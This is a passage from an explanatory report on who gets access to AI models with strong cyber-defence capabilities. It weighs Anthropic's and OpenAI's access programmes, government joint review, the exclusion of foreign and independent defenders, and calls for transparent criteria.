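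CAISI, the government's testing centre, now renamed and abbreviated CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) cites two former officials who say that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could alter the centre's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money. It receives $10 million a year, a tenth of the value of the usage credits that Anthropic set aside for Project Glasswing.

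### The government's part in Specialized Access

After the June shutdown, Anthropic coordinated with the government on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could use Mythos 5. The government still takes part in access decisions through the joint review of applications for Specialized Access, the tier that Glasswing members joined in October.

This resembles the third step in the June order, in which officials help select a developer's trusted partners. But the order concerns early access to new models, while Specialized Access is a standing programme. A practice that may have begun as a way to manage a few launches now affects who can do some of the most sensitive security work on models that are already available.

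Joint review has practical advantages. Suppose a firm asks to test a dam's control systems and claims to have the operator's permission. A federal agency could check with the operator, and might know that a foreign intelligence service secretly owns the firm. Anthropic would struggle to find this out alone.

The applicant, however, has to satisfy two reviewers with different interests. A firm whose staff publicly criticise the government, as Stamos did, might worry about how officials will treat its application. The June order would not help the firm challenge a refusal, because it expressly creates no right enforceable against the government in court.

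### Open criteria or critical software first

OpenAI and Anthropic agree that some capabilities need restrictions, but they have argued for admitting different groups first. OpenAI prefers letting many defenders apply for verification under objective criteria to choosing a short list of organisations. It argued in June that government-controlled access keeps the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Attackers also target organisations that aren't on a list, and those defenders may face the same attacks with weaker tools. Published criteria also let rejected applicants see what to improve, whereas an invitation may depend on whom the company already knows. OpenAI doesn't fully follow this principle, because its Daybreak criteria leave room for judgement.

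Anthropic's case for starting with the most critical software is strongest when a model is new and repairs are slow. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same program to store X-rays. If they all get the model at once, the supplier may receive 1,000 reports of the same flaw and waste time sorting through them. If the supplier gets the model first, it can fix the flaw once for everyone. But giving the supplier early access doesn't help a hospital that has accidentally left one of its own servers open to the internet, because the supplier will never examine that server.

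A short first stage for critical suppliers, followed by open applications, would address most of both companies' concerns. Both have moved towards this arrangement. Anthropic has opened its programme to applicants, and OpenAI starts its most permissive models with a small group. The remaining dispute is mainly about how long the first stage should last and who chooses its members.

Axios objects more broadly that two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm with early access can find flaws its competitors miss and use those results to win their customers. In an unnamed firm's comparison, one in six confirmed bugs was found only by Mythos 5.2, so the advantage seems real but limited. Axios also points out that selective access lets the developers make money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them away from attackers.

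Letting the government choose doesn't remove the problem. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained in June that officials were deciding who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight." A neutral board, like the one proposed in the 2021 survey of foundation models, would avoid both conflicts of interest if it neither sold models nor answered to the White House. It would still need to publish its criteria, or applicants would have to trust its judgement.

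### Testing the complaints about fairness

Small organisations had good reason to complain in the spring, when Glasswing's criterion favoured large suppliers. The June order directed federal officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". A small hospital can now also apply for Defense Access, if it has staff who can use it.

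Anthropic excludes independent researchers from its two higher tiers, which confirms the complaint in their case. The companies' concern is reasonable, because an organisation can supervise its staff and has more to lose from misuse. They could address it by letting a university or an established security firm sponsor researchers and take responsibility for supervising them, without having to employ them.

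The evidence of unequal treatment is clearest for foreign applicants. Glasswing had admitted organisations from more than 15 countries, and on 1 June the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land (2026). Less than two weeks later, the US government barred every foreign national from the newest models, regardless of their employer or record. When access to Mythos 5 resumed, US organisations got it first. Foreign partners could presumably still use the older Mythos Preview, because the directive did not cover Anthropic's other models.

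Shutting out foreign defenders also makes Americans less secure. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, is Swedish, but companies around the world use his software. A rule based on nationality would keep him from using the model to find flaws that put American users at risk.

Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. This doesn't show that the lobbying worked, or that it was always improper. Lobbying can give Anthropic information it needs, such as how many towns depend on a water company's software. But a large company can more easily pay people to make its case, and a small supplier with equally important software may never get a meeting.

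Anthropic didn't name the organisations it added in June, so outsiders can't check whether better-connected ones had an advantage. The company has some reason for secrecy, since a list of partners could help attackers choose targets. It could instead publish how many organisations applied and how many it accepted, broken down by size, country and type of work.
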